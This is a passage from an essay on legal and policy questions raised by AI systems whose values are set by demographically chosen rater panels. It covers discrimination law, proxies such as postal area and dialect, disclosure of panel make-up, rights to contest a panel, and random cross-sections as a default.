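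If the landlord chose the panel to favour White applicants, a court should readily find discrimination. The law is less clear if he only wanted neighbours who would get on. Employers can't defend discrimination by citing their customers' preferences, and the same rule should apply to a landlord who cites his tenants'.

If the landlord tried to be fairer by matching the panel to each applicant, two people who sent identical messages could get different scores because of their race. Title VII explicitly bans this kind of adjustment in employment tests, and the EEOC's manual gives the example of different pass marks for different races. The landlord would do better to drop the score and check everyone's references and payment records by the same standard.

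Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI to decide whether claimants had a good reason for missing an appointment. Claimants can't take their claims elsewhere, and a wrong decision may leave them without money for food. Letting each claimant choose the panel that sets the AI's values would not solve the problem, because those who knew which panels were lenient would do better than others with the same excuse.

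Yet the argument for shared experience is also strongest here. A rater who has always owned a car may not believe that someone missed an appointment because a bus didn't come. The agency could recruit people who have lived on benefits, without asking about their race, and include them among raters drawn from the wider public. It should also write down what counts as a good reason, so that raters apply a public rule and rely less on their own values.

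### Would a ban push selection into proxies?

A company that may not select raters by race can still select them by something correlated with race, such as where they live. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 raters are Black, and 200 raters live in one postal area, 160 of them Black. Using only raters from that area raises the Black share of the panel from 30% to 80% without anyone mentioning race. It also leaves out 140 of the 300 Black raters. The panel would over-represent one neighbourhood and probably one income level, so it would be an even worse guide to what Black people think than a panel selected by race.

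Dialect works in a similar way. The Parker Group also matched callers to voters by regional accent, though Ferrill did not sue over that. A language model could go further by detecting a user's dialect from a few messages and imitating the judgments of people who write that way. The EU's ban on inferring race from biometric data might cover voice recordings, but probably not writing style.

US law forbids deliberate proxies. In one example from the EEOC's manual, a recruiter violates Title VII by discarding applications from mostly Black or Latino zip codes. Accidental proxies are harder to address legally. The main tool is disparate-impact law, which makes a neutral-looking hiring rule unlawful if it disadvantages one group much more than others and the employer can't show that the job requires it.

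The federal government is now trying to restrict that tool. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the Justice Department issued an opinion a week after the Alabama order and repeated the order's phrase about a colorblind Constitution. The department argued that the EEOC's guidelines punish employers for unequal results without regard to their likely intent, and it would limit liability to practices that suggest intentional discrimination. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* reports the department's complaint that the guidelines pushed employers to consider race. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to withdraw them has gone to the White House for review.

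The opinion does not bind courts, and Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991. But if courts adopt the department's view, a company that uses postal areas or writing style will face much less legal risk unless someone can show that it chose them in order to discriminate.

A stricter rule could follow Washington state, which lists presumptively invalid reasons for removing jurors. A similar list for AI could include postal area, name, school and dialect. A developer who wanted to use one of these proxies would have to show that it improved predictions even after the system had asked users or raters directly about their views. Most proxies would probably fail this test, since demographic traits themselves add little once a system knows a few of a person's answers.

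Checking for proxies requires data on the traits that developers are banned from using. An auditor can't discover that a panel is 80% Black if nobody recorded race. The EU's exception for correcting bias is a useful model because it lets a developer hold sensitive data for testing without letting the system use it to choose a panel.

### Disclosing the panel

Gordon and colleagues want operators to publish the make-up of their panels and release a working version of the model, so that anyone can see how a different panel would rule. They do not claim that disclosure makes outcomes fair, and they admit that a designer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model.

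A rejected tenant would need to know more than the raters' demographic percentages. She would need to know how the company recruited them, what question they answered, whether anyone selected them by trait, and how often a random cross-section would have ruled differently. But publishing everything could expose the raters. If a panel includes only one Pacific Islander, her race and scores together may be enough to identify her. Companies could combine small groups in their public reports and let an independent auditor see the details.

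Platforms could also use disclosure as an excuse. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms might blame a simulated jury for decisions they don't want to defend. They insist that the organisation remains responsible, and the law should hold it responsible too.

### A right to contest the panel

A Batson challenge is a helpful comparison, but an AI's operator would have to create conditions that already exist in court. A defendant sees the jurors, knows which side removed the others and has a lawyer who can object before a judge. Someone turned down by software may not know that a panel was involved. A useful right to object would first require notice of the panel's involvement, then let the person object even if the panel excluded a group other than their own, and send the objection to a reviewer who does not work for the operator.

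Software lets a reviewer run the same text past another panel in seconds, whereas nobody can repeat a trial with another jury. One reversal would prove little, since close cases often change by chance. But if the chosen panel rejects an applicant whom 90 out of 100 random panels would have accepted, the choice of panel almost certainly made the difference. The reviewer would not have to decide whether anyone meant to discriminate, which is where many Batson challenges fail. The test would still depend on how well the system predicts real people, so disputed cases with serious consequences should go to human beings.

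A successful objection should replace a skewed panel with a cross-section, not with a panel of the objector's choice. Similarly, a Batson challenge gives a defendant no right to a jury of a particular race. If objectors could choose the panel, both sides would compete for seats, and the more persistent side would win.

### Random cross-sections and stated values

For AI systems that judge other people, the safest default is to have a random cross-section of people set the values. Random selection requires no assumptions about how any group thinks, and it denies nobody work because of race or sex. The pool must also be representative, since a platform whose members are mostly young graduates will produce panels of mostly young graduates, however fairly it draws the names.

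Even on a large random panel, the majority can outvote a small group. When a comment insults a particular group, the developer could add raters who have experienced that kind of abuse and report their judgment separately from the overall percentage. An operator that ignored their judgment would then have to explain why.

For private use, asking people what they value usually works better than asking who they are. The widower could say that loyalty matters more to him than companionship, then change his mind after seeing the answer. He would still be giving the company sensitive information, because European law protects religious and philosophical beliefs as well as ethnic origin. He should therefore be able to delete it.

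Stated values can also lead to discrimination in some settings. A landlord could leave out demographics and tell the AI that he values quiet homes without cooking smells or visiting relatives. An applicant from a large immigrant family might then lose the flat just as surely as if the landlord had chosen the raters by race. Anyone who lets an AI apply stated values to other people should have to show that each value is relevant to the decision, and check whom the system turns away.
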